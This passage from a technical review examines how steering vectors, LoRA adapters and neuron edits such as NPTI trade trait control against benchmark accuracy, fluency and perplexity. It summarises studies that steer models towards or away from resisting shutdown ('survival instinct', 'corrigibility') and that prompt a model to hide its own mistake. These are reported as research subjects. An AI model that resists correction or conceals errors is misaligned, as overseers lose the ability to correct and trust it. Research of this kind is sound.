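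Here W is a layer's weight matrix, b is a constant vector that the layer adds, and m is the strength of the edit. A steering vector changes only b and a LoRA adapter changes only W, while fine-tuning can change both. This form lets us vary the strength of each edit in the same way, but equal values of m need not do equal damage. Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve ability better than steering, because its many small steps address several behaviours and so need not disturb unrelated answers at random. They did not test this, and scaling experiments on adapters provide more direct evidence.

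The decline in utility depends on a function that Xu and colleagues call validity:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Validity, D(m), is 1 when the edited activation is in the normal region and approaches 0 far from it. The constant m₀ is the edit strength at which the activation lies in the region. L is large if the edit moves the activation along the region rather than out of it, and p sets how quickly validity declines. All three can differ between positive and negative edits. Utility is a constant multiple of D(m) plus an offset. Preference also includes the push towards the trait, so its main term is proportional to m · D(m).

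With the invented values m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 4. The push towards the trait, m · D(m), is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at those strengths. Beyond a strength of 2, a stronger edit makes the model less capable and also weakens the trait. With p = ½, the push would level off instead of falling.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their tasks were a classification test for psychopathy, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a curve no better than the average of the data, and negative for a worse one. They also used curves fitted to one set of questions to predict another set.

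| Edit | Preference, fitted | Preference, predicted | Utility, fitted | Utility, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of selected weights | 0.97 to 0.99 | −12.03 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.99 | −3.07 to 0.99 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.83 to 0.99 | −0.56 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Steering vector | 0.93 to 0.99 | −0.14 to 0.99 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.37 to 0.99 |

The close fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the utility curve has eight adjustable constants and the preference curve has nine. The predictions are a harder test. The utility curves predicted well for adapters and steering vectors, with an R² of at least 0.95 in 29 of 30 cases, but for fine-tuned weights R² was below 0.75 in half of the 12 cases. A loss curve measured on one set of questions can therefore predict the loss on similar questions well for some kinds of edit, but not for all.

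None of these figures shows that leaving the normal region causes the damage. Xu and colleagues infer D(m) from the decline in utility it is supposed to explain, and other functions with a peak and two long tails might also fit. They used their analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT, which rewards a gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. It had the highest combined score for concept, instruction following and fluency in four of six comparisons on AxBench. But this doesn't show that their explanation is right, because training a model to keep sensible answers probable should protect its fluency whatever causes the damage.

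### Direction as well as length

Both explanations imply that the damage depends on the direction of the edit as well as its length. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) express this in one formula. If steering moves an activation from h to x, they define the collateral damage as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where the matrix Σ records how large the model's activations usually are along each direction, and how directions occur together. For a steering vector v at strength α, this becomes α² · vᵀΣv. The damage is again quadratic in strength, but two vectors of the same length can have very different values of vᵀΣv.

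In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the average collateral damage correlated with accuracy at below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is only limited support for the formula, because almost any quantity that grows with the size of an edit will correlate with a fall in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also used the formula to choose edits. Their method searches for the new activation with the least collateral damage, while holding the activation's length and its alignment with the target direction fixed.

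A small part of a steering vector can also have a disproportionate effect on the trait. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply a behaviour's response curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. The sharpest directions made up 1% to 5% of a standard vector's squared length. Steering along them alone moved the behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the setting. Removing them shortened the vector by less than 3% and reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of four. They measured curvature in the target behaviour rather than in benchmark scores, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a vector's length alone can predict its effects at higher strengths.

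### Next-token probabilities and cross-entropy

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a model simple enough for exact proofs. Each token in its vocabulary belongs to one concept, each text contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned every next-token probability perfectly. They build the steering vector in the usual way.

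In this model, steering raises the logit of each token z by α times M(z), apart from a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after texts with the target concept minus its average after the contrasting texts. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average for the model's current output. But steering keeps raising that average, so it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M. An invented example with three tokens shows the pattern:

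| Steering strength (α) | "fine" (M = 0) | "cheerful" (M = 1) | "ecstatic" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 35% | 27% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 90% |

"Cheerful" belongs to the target concept, but its probability rises and then falls as the edit gets stronger. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. This suggests a useful middle range of strengths in which the model favours the concept but still has a varied vocabulary. At higher strengths a few tokens dominate, which would explain answers such as the repeated "like" from the humorous Qwen model. The total probability of the target concept, however, keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

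They measure damage by cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity on a text, so an increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 11%. For small strengths the increase is

½Vα²

where V is the variance of M across possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. In the example above, V is 0.44. There is no linear term because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and at the bottom of a smooth curve a small step in any direction has almost no effect. The formula also shows which vectors do the most damage at a given strength: those that raise some of the model's likely tokens and lower others by large amounts.

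Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. This follows for a perfectly trained model tested on the same kind of text it learned from. A chat model isn't optimal at predicting web pages, so a small edit could in principle help it. They tested eleven language models, ranging from a few million to several billion parameters, on a million tokens of web text, using steering vectors for traits and topics such as evil, joy and depression. In all eleven, the loss followed a U-shaped curve around zero steering strength. They also estimated the probability of the steered concept by having a judge model label sampled answers. This probability mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

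The simple model has no normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales its activations before further processing. Normalisation limits the effect of strength. Once αv is much longer than the original activation, the rescaled activation depends almost entirely on the direction of v, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for standard transformers, and the measured cross-entropy levelled off at large strengths. Normalisation also explains why the proportional movement that Wolf and colleagues assume can't continue indefinitely.

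To choose a strength, they recommend finding the point at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching only below it for the strongest trait that stays within a set limit on cross-entropy. The earlier example also set a limit on the loss, but this method doesn't require the loss to be exactly quadratic.

### Where the accounts differ

All three accounts predict that weak steering has a large effect on the trait relative to the capability loss, and that this loss levels off at very high strengths. But they measure different things, and their curves differ at intermediate strengths.

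| | Wolf and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Taimeskhanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | Probability of the correct answer | Log-odds of two prepared answers | Cross-entropy on ordinary text |
| Best strength for capability | At or near zero | Near zero, possibly to one side | Exactly zero in the simple model |
| Effect of reversing the edit | Same loss | Loss can differ | Same loss at small strengths |
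| Trait at high strengths | Approaches its maximum | Levels off or declines | Approaches its maximum in the simple model |

Some evidence favours the more flexible curve of Xu and colleagues. They found that small edits sometimes raised utility slightly, which a curve with its peak fixed at zero can't reproduce. Their curve also has separate constants for the two directions, which is consistent with Izawa and colleagues' finding that coherence collapsed sooner when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. But the curve could also fit the opposite result, so it doesn't explain why amplification should be worse.

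A better test would use many small strengths on both sides of zero, with the same questions each time. If an edit lowers accuracy from 70% to 69.5%, and the original and edited models' marks on each question have a correlation of 0.9, the test would need about 6,500 questions to distinguish the loss from chance, according to the paired formula from the previous section. The 300 questions that Wolf and colleagues used can show the broad shape of the curve, but not whether its peak is exactly at zero.

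Researchers could also fit each curve to the results at weak and moderate strengths and see which best predicts the results at strong ones. A quadratic curve with no floor should fail first. The trait matters as much as the benchmark scores, because if the model's preference for answers with the trait declined at high strengths, that would contradict the assumption that steering keeps separating those answers from answers without it.

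Testing the off-manifold explanation needs a different experiment, which varies the direction of the edit while keeping its length the same. If damage comes from leaving the normal region, an edit should do more harm in a direction in which activations rarely vary than in one in which they often do. The formula of Nguyen and colleagues predicts roughly the opposite, because Σ gives the most weight to directions in which activations are usually large. Running both kinds of edit on the same benchmark and measuring how far each moves activations from those of ordinary text would show which prediction is right.

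## What strength sweeps show when a steering vector is added

In a strength sweep, researchers raise the steering strength step by step and test the model each time. Most models tolerated some steering in these sweeps, but how much they tolerated depended heavily on which abilities the researchers tested. Before these sweeps, in 2023, Panickssery and colleagues added steering vectors to Llama 2 13B at strengths of 1 and −1, and its MMLU scores barely changed. However, two strengths can't show where a loss begins, and MMLU usually requires only a single letter as an answer.

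### An early sweep on Gemma-2-2B

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, steered Gemma-2-2B at its twelfth layer. They scaled every steering vector to a length of 1, so the strength equaled the length of the added vector. They tested the model on MMLU and MMLU-Pro at strengths up to 200, and measured its perplexity on web text at strengths up to 300.

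Soo and colleagues built steering vectors in four different ways, and all four showed the same pattern as strength increased. Below a strength of 50, both benchmark scores stayed close to the unedited model's. They fell sharply between 50 and 150 and approached zero above 150. Perplexity began to rise noticeably at about 40.

Guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU, so scores near zero suggest that Gemma stopped giving readable answers at high steering strengths. The steep decline therefore reflects both lost knowledge and a lost ability to answer in the required format.

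The evidence that strengths below 50 are safe is weaker. Soo and colleagues used the first five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 285 in total. At 50% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, enough to hide a small loss. They also found that three of the four kinds of vector slightly improved MMLU-Pro at low strengths, and suggested that weak steering might act like helpful noise. With so few questions, the improvement could be chance. The benchmark results also come from vectors for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories, so they provide little evidence about ordinary personality traits.

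### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reversed the usual order of the experiment by first setting a limit on acceptable capability loss and then finding the strongest steering within it. He then checked whether the result held on new questions. He calls the largest gain available under each limit the behaviour-capability frontier.

The experiment covered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and version 0.3 of Mistral. None of the seven behaviours is a Big Five trait, but several are close to values:

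- sycophancy: agreeing with the user's opinion
- refusal: declining requests
- hallucination: inventing facts or accepting false premises
- corrigibility: accepting correction or shutdown
- survival instinct: favouring the model's own continued operation
- myopic reward: preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later
- AI coordination: cooperating with other AI systems

For each behaviour, Raj built a vector at every layer by contrastive activation addition and chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most. He measured the behaviour as the probability of the matching answer when the model chose between two. At the chosen layer, he tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and tested the model on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). He limited the loss on each benchmark to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points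 and kept the strength that increased the behaviour most within that limit. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval also had to lie within the limit, so an edit could fail because its effect was uncertain, not only because it was harmful.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations. Raj fixed the setting for each one, then tested it unchanged on separate behaviour and benchmark questions.

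| Loss budget | Combinations with any usable strength | Combinations that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

Of the 24 settings chosen under the strictest limit, 1 point, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Under the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 settings still changed the behaviour and 44 stayed within the limit. Relaxing the limit to 5 points added only three successes.

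The poor result at 1 point doesn't show that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point. Suppose an edit changes whether 100 of 1,500 answers are correct, half for the better and half for the worse. The average change is zero, but the standard error is √100 / 1,500, or 0.67 points, so the interval extends down to −1.3 points and the edit fails. It easily passes at 3 points. Some settings also passed the selection stage by luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. Raj warns that conservative confidence bounds may explain part of the low survival rate.

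Across the 109 distinct settings chosen under the three budgets, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions, compared with 12.5 on the questions used for selection. The average gain was 16.8 points in Llama 2 and 16.3 in Mistral, but 8.8 in Llama 3.1 and 8.1 in Qwen2.5. Because these averages combine all three budgets, they don't show how much more a developer gains by accepting a larger loss.

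### Control directions

To find out whether the gains depended on the direction of the vector, Raj tested three kinds of control at each of the 109 settings, with 20 vectors of each kind:

- A random vector had the same length as the real one.
- A shuffled vector came from the same pairs of answers, but with the high and low labels swapped at random.
- A matched-disruption vector had a random direction and a length chosen to change the model's next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts by as much as the real vector did.

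On average, each kind of control moved the behaviour by less than half a percentage point. The third comparison is the most useful because it shows that disrupting the model's output to the same degree doesn't produce the behaviour, so general disruption doesn't explain the gains.

In individual settings, the real vector exceeded the shuffled vectors less often than the random ones. It exceeded the top 2.5% of the random vectors' range in 96% of settings, but exceeded the same threshold for the shuffled vectors in only 72%, and in barely half of the settings for Llama 3.1. By chance, a shuffled vector can keep part of the real direction, or its reverse, and rescaling the vector to full length magnifies that part.

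Raj measured the controls' effect on behaviour but not on benchmark scores. The results therefore don't show whether a random vector of the same length would have lowered MMLU scores as much, or how much of the loss came from the trait rather than from adding any vector of that length.

### Losses outside the budget

The settings Raj chose under the 3-point budget did more damage on tests that were not used to choose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks.

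The GSM8K figure is imprecise because Raj used only 64 questions. A loss of 10.2 points is between six and seven questions, and only 14 of the 56 combinations had a loss that he could distinguish from zero. Averaging the combinations removes only some of the noise, because they share the same questions. Still, a larger loss on GSM8K makes sense, because the model has to write out its reasoning instead of choosing a letter.

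Raj also collected free-text answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, again at the 3-point settings. When steered against refusal, Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts. When steered towards hallucination, it did the same on 5. The other three models had no such failures. Raj removed these prompts before a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the answers, so the ratings omit the most obvious damage.

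The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, also show that an effect on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to ordinary writing:

| Behaviour | Steered against | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Hallucination rose slightly when the model was steered in either direction, possibly because steering made the answers less accurate and the judge counted the errors as hallucination. The difference is too small to be sure. In general, though, when the trait is itself a kind of error, damage to the model can look like successful steering.

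### Honesty and compassion in a 70-billion-parameter model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used steering to try to restore two human values, honesty and compassion, that instructions had suppressed in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To suppress honesty, they gave the model a role in which it had made a serious mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and told it to deflect questions about it. To suppress compassion, they told it to be dismissive towards people in distress.

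The comparison covers three rules for deciding how far to move each token's activation. All three use the same direction, which comes from a classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest answers, or compassionate from dismissive ones. A token's projection is its position along that direction. The classifier also provides a threshold between the two kinds of answer.

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coeff (SwFC) is ordinary steering. It adds the same vector to every token.
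- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves a token alone if it is above the threshold. It moves every token below the threshold to the same target, which lies α standard deviations above the average for honest answers.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also leaves tokens above the threshold alone. It moves each of the others by 2α times its distance from the threshold, so a token that is only just below it hardly moves.

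Suppose the threshold is at 0, honest answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and dishonest answers average −1. The strengths that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty were 4 for SwFC, 36 for StTP and 4 for StMP. With these invented projections, the three rules would move tokens as follows:

| Token | Projection | Moved by SwFC | Moved by StTP | Moved by StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
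| Dishonest | −1 | 8 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Neutral | −0.1 | 8 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Honest | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Neutral tokens matter most for capability. A question about chemistry is neither honest nor dishonest, but if its tokens fall slightly below the threshold, StTP moves them almost as far as it moves the tokens of a lie. Herbster and colleagues found that in Llama the activations of neutral text lay below or around the honesty threshold. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, so nothing in its training ensured that neutral text would fall above the threshold.

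The effect on MMLU was large. The trait scores in the next table run from 0 to 100 and come from a language model judge. The first row gives the unsteered model's trait scores when it was told to be dishonest or dismissive, and its ordinary MMLU score.

| Rule | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
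| SwFC | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

StMP stayed within about 3 points of the original MMLU score for both values, while StTP lost 16 points under honesty steering. At higher strengths of compassion steering, SwFC fell below 25%, the level expected from guessing.

StMP also restored less honesty than the other rules, so part of its advantage may come from steering less effectively. It still lost only about 0.9 MMLU points for every 10 points of honesty gained, compared with 2.5 for SwFC and 3.1 for StTP. But losses tend to accelerate with strength, so these ratios can't replace a comparison at equal honesty gains. StMP was already at the highest strength tried, so the experiment doesn't show how many MMLU points it would have lost by raising honesty to 77. The compassion result is more convincing, since StMP came within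 7 points of the best trait score and lost almost nothing on MMLU.

The coherence scores showed little sign of these losses. Under honesty steering, StTP's answers scored 87 for coherence, compared with 95 for the model when told to be honest, and still passed the limit that Herbster and colleagues had set. The judge rated only answers about honesty, while MMLU tested other subjects, so a developer who checked only the steered conversations would have missed most of the damage. Izawa and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which coherence collapsed while MMLU scores hardly changed.

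That gap also affects an experiment with *Among Us*, a game in which two players secretly work against the rest. Steering those two towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute the change to honesty because they say the two rules cause no measurable capability loss. This is hard to accept for StTP, because the same vector lowered its MMLU score. The StMP result is better evidence that honesty made the two players lose more often.

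Testing only single answers can also underestimate the capability loss. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, coherence under SwFC declined over the conversation. The share of repeated four-word sequences within one answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn under SwFC, but stayed stable under StMP.

StTP failed in only one model. In Qwen3.6-27B, it preserved capability under honesty steering as well. The rule and the vector-building method were the same, so whether StTP is safe depends on where a given model places neutral text.

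### Two conflicting results on personality

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, claim that they can steer all the Big Five traits without affecting fluency or general capabilities. Their method, which they call hybrid layer selection, adds the trait vector at two layers. The layer that responds most strongly to the trait on neutral prompts receives 80% of the weight, and the layer that responds most strongly to the current prompt receives 20%.

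They chose the steering strength by raising it until the average fluency rating was about to drop below 3.5 out of 5. They then tested three models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, using one strength per model and steering each trait in both directions. The averages below, in percentage points, are calculated from the ten scores they published for each model.

| Model | Strength | Average change, MMLU | Largest fall, MMLU | Average change, ARC | Largest fall, ARC |
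|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4 | −0.9 | 2.2 | −2.2 | 6 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 6 | −2.0 | 5.4 | −3.9 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 6 | −1.0 | 3.9 | −2.6 | 6 |

Bhandari and colleagues are right that capability does not collapse in these tests, but steering probably reduces it somewhat. Scores fell in 23 of the 30 comparisons on each test. The comparisons aren't independent, because the ten for each model share one unsteered score, and if that score were high by chance, all ten edits would look harmful. But this is unlikely to have happened in all three models and on both tests.

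The tests were also too small to establish that the edits were harmless. Nine of the eleven MMLU scores for Llama correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 218. If the test had 218 questions, each score had a standard error of about 3 points. Bhandari and colleagues say they used 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, but every ARC score is a whole percentage, which suggests they rounded the scores or used fewer questions.

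Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. Using PsySET, their benchmark for steering emotions and personality, they found that text quality fell quickly as they raised the strength of a steering vector. Their most detailed figures are for emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged whether each answer expressed the intended emotion and rated its fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

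| Source of the vector | Layers steered | Strength | Answers with the emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 0 | Not applicable | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| GoEmotions | 16 and 17 | 3 | 50% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| GoEmotions | 16 and 17 | 5 | 75% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| GoEmotions | All | 0.55 | 70% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| EmoTranslate | All | 0.55 | 73% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| EmoTranslate | All | 0.8 | 92% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

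GoEmotions is a collection of texts labelled by emotion, and EmoTranslate contains everyday sentences, each in a neutral and an emotional version. For comparison, giving the model an instruction with a few examples produced the emotion in 85% to 87% of answers, with fluency of at least 4.6. Fine-tuning also kept fluency high.

The last two rows are relevant to a disagreement between theories of steering. Xu and colleagues propose a curve in which a trait's expression can weaken at high strengths, forming an upside-down U. Here the emotion became more common even as coherence fell to 1.7. The decline might begin at still higher strengths. A judge who only has to name the emotion might also miss the decline, because a stream of angry words still counts as anger.

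For personality, Banayeeanzade and colleagues limited each method to strengths that didn't reduce text quality. At those strengths, adding an extraversion vector at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt in two tests, one based on everyday situations and one on writing style. They emphasise the drawbacks of strong steering but agree with Bhandari and colleagues that there is a usable range of strengths.

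### Why the studies disagree

The two studies conflict much less when compared on the same kind of test. Bhandari and colleagues measured both fluency and benchmark accuracy, and some of their edits reduced fluency considerably. Steering Ministral-8B towards low openness lowered fluency from 5.0 to 3.4, while MMLU fell by only 0.9 points and ARC by 3. Steering Llama-3-8B towards low conscientiousness lowered fluency from 4.7 to 3.4, with a loss of 0.9 points on MMLU and none on ARC. On fluency alone, their results show much the same problem as those of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, whose main evidence of damage is rated text quality.

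The two kinds of test give different results for which edits are more harmful. In Llama-3-8B, steering towards low openness, conscientiousness, extraversion or agreeableness, or towards high neuroticism, lowered fluency by an average of 0.9, while steering the other way raised it by 0.2. ARC accuracy showed the opposite pattern, falling by an average of 1.2 points in the first case and 3.2 in the second. The difference in ARC could easily be noise, but it gives no sign that the edits that hurt fluency also hurt reasoning more.

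These fluency figures need some caution because readers cannot check how the judge was told to score fluency. The fluency prompt that Bhandari and colleagues published is an instruction to rate the personality trait again, rather than the quality of the writing. This is probably a mistake in the appendix, because the trait and fluency scores differ widely. Answers steered towards low neuroticism, for example, scored 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency.

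The choice of layers also matters a great deal. In the PsySET table by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, two rows use vectors built in the same way from GoEmotions and produce the emotion in 70% and 75% of answers. Fluency was 1.6 when every layer was steered and 4.3 when only layers 16 and 17 were. Since the trait change is nearly the same, this is good evidence that steering every layer can do unnecessary damage. But the EmoTranslate vector kept fluency at 4.5 when added to every layer, so the quality of the vector can matter as much as where it is added.

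Whether the hybrid method protects capability is less clear. Bhandari and colleagues compared it with steering at only the fixed layer or only the changing one. In Llama-3-8B, the average gap between high-trait and low-trait answers was 2.64 points on a five-point scale for the hybrid, 1.47 for the fixed layer and 0.98 for the changing layer. They didn't publish benchmark scores for the two simpler versions. They say that giving the changing layer more than 30% of the weight reduced general capability, but they give no figures.

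Raj's results suggest that the most responsive layers may also cause the most side effects. He added vectors of the same relative length at seven depths. Steering one behaviour changed the others most at 42% of the way through the model, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at the other depths. In Llama 2 and Mistral, 42% was also the best depth for steering most of the seven behaviours.

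Strength is the hardest explanation to test, because the studies measure it in different units.

| Study | Addition at a strength of 1 | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| Soo and colleagues | A vector of length 1 at one layer | 0 to 300 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | A vector of length 1 at each steered layer | About 0.2 to 0.8 in all layers, 1 to 8 in a few |
| Raj | A vector of the average length for the seven behaviours at that layer | −2 to 2 |
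| Herbster and colleagues, SwFC | The average gap between answers with and without the value | 1 to 5 |

The length of an addition is hard to compare across models. An addition of length 5 noticeably reduced fluency in Llama-3.1-8B, while one of nearly 50 left MMLU almost unchanged in Gemma-2-2B. The tests differ, but so does the usual size of the models' activations. Raj therefore also divides the length of the addition by the typical length of an activation at that layer. If activations usually have a length of 20 and the vector has a length of 4, a strength of 1.5 adds a length of 6, which is a relative strength of 0.3. Relative strength is a useful common scale, but across Raj's 56 settings it predicted damage to fluency better than damage to mathematics. Its rank correlation was 0.82 with the increase in a measure closely related to perplexity, and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K.

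Within each study, stronger steering did more harm once it passed a certain point, so differences in strength must explain part of the disagreement. Bhandari and colleagues stopped when fluency reached their limit, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues continued well past that point. The hybrid study ran benchmarks at only one strength per model, so we can't tell how close its settings were to a steep decline.

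Models differ, but not in a simple pattern. With the same procedure and an allowed loss of 3 points, 12 of Raj's 14 settings for Qwen2.5 passed on new questions, compared with 8 of 14 for Mistral. With an allowed loss of 1 point, Mistral did best, with 4 of 5 settings passing, while all 3 of Llama 2's failed. The benchmark that limited the strength was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag in the other three models. A strength that is safe for one model, or on one benchmark, is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

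## What editing neurons and interpretable features costs

A steering vector usually changes every number in the residual stream. Neuron edits and feature steering change only selected parts of the model's computation, which is meant to spare abilities unrelated to the trait. The losses from these two methods range from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's mathematical ability, and two teams got very different results from the same method on the same model.

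### How many neurons a trait edit changes

Deng and colleagues' neuron edit, Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction (NPTI), boosts the neurons linked to the wanted end of a trait and suppresses those linked to the other end. They identified these neurons from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's answers to about 36,000 questions per trait, using a 10-point gap in activity as the threshold.

Many neurons pass this test, because extraverted and introverted answers differ in vocabulary, punctuation and subject matter, and a neuron that responds to any of these can show a 10-point gap. Zheng and colleagues compared neurons' average activations under high-trait and low-trait prompts in the same model. In layer 12, the two averages differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, for between 21% and 40% of neurons, depending on the trait.

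Zheng and colleagues counted an average of 21,223 selected neurons for the high end of a trait and 22,140 for the low end, so Deng and colleagues' figure of around 20,000 seems to cover only one end. NPTI changes both groups whether it raises or lowers the trait, so a single edit can affect about 43,000 of the model's 458,752 neurons, or 9%.

The changes are also large. NPTI adds 1.4 · a₉₅ · f(δ) to each boosted neuron, where a₉₅ scales the increase to the neuron's normal activity and

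f(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(|δ| − 0.15)))

| Gap in activity (δ) | f(δ) | Amount added, as a share of a₉₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.38 | 53% |
| 15 points | 0.50 | 70% |
| 30 points | 0.82 | 115% |

The edit raises the activation of even a barely qualifying neuron by about half the level it normally exceeds on only 5% of tokens. This increase applies to every token, including those in a mathematics problem.

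The effect of adding c to a neuron's value depends on the text. LLaMA's feed-forward networks multiply each neuron's value by g, a second weighted sum of the input, before writing the result to the residual stream. The addition therefore changes what the neuron writes by c · g, and g can be positive or negative. The additions evidently combine to produce the trait on questions about personality, but on algebra they may point in almost any direction, much like the random pushes in Wolf and colleagues' theory of steering.

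Deng and colleagues found signs that many of the selected neurons harm fluency more than they strengthen the trait. When they removed the weighting f(δ), so that neurons with small gaps were edited as strongly as those with large ones, trait scores barely changed but fluency fell for most traits. Lowering the 10-point threshold added more neurons, which gradually strengthened agreeableness but made the text less fluent.

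### Losses in mathematics and factual recall

In April 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct after using NPTI to raise and lower each Big Five trait. Accuracy on GSM8K, originally 75.4%, fell by 5 to 66 percentage points depending on the edit. On TriviaQA, exact matches fell from 66.4% by an average of 5.1 points when they raised a trait and 6.5 when they lowered it. Exact matches on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, hardly changed, rising by an average of 0.5 points in one direction and falling by 1.5 in the other.

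The small drop on HotpotQA is weak evidence that the edit did little harm, because the unedited model answered only 13% of the questions correctly. The 1.5-point drop is 11% of those correct answers, about the same proportion as on TriviaQA. With 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.1 points, so the test is too small to distinguish a loss of that proportion from no loss.

GSM8K scores may have fallen most because the problems take several steps, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. If a problem takes six steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it solves 74% of such problems. At 85% per step, it solves only 38%. TriviaQA questions require only a single fact, so a similar decline in reliability would lower scores far less.

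### Separating the common cost from the effect of direction

Raising and lowering a trait both reduced GSM8K accuracy, though by different amounts. A simple calculation splits the change into a part common to both directions and a part that depends on the direction:

common = (change when raised + change when lowered) / 2

direction-dependent = (change when raised − change when lowered) / 2

Raising openness changed the score by −17.59 points, and lowering it changed the score by −66.03. The common part is the average of the two, −41.81. The direction-dependent part is +24.22, meaning that the result was 24.22 points above that average when openness was raised and 24.22 below it when openness was lowered. The table gives both parts for all five traits, along with the total number of neurons that Zheng and colleagues counted at the two ends of each trait.

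| Trait | Neurons selected | Raised | Lowered | Common | Direction-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 59,983 | −17.6 | −66.0 | −41.8 | +24.2 |
| Extraversion | 51,946 | −14.6 | −60.3 | −37.4 | +22.9 |
| Agreeableness | 42,091 | −15.1 | −33.2 | −24.2 | +9.1 |
| Neuroticism | 35,524 | −27.6 | −15.1 | −21.3 | −6.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 27,275 | −5.2 | −29.3 | −17.3 | +12.1 |

Ranking the five traits by common loss gives the same order as ranking them by number of selected neurons, and the correlation between the two is 0.98. This suggests that much of the damage comes from how much of the model the edit changes. But five traits is a small sample, and the traits with more selected neurons may also be the ones that alter the model's writing more.

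The direction-dependent part is harder to interpret. It would be zero if experimenters added and subtracted the same vector and the loss grew purely with the square of the strength. NPTI's two directions aren't exact opposites, however. Raising a trait boosts one group of neurons and suppresses the other, lowering it does the reverse, and the groups differ in size and function. A value far from zero could therefore come from this asymmetry, or from the trait itself helping or hurting mathematics. The common part doesn't isolate the loss due to editing alone either, since measuring that would take a control edit of equally many randomly chosen neurons.

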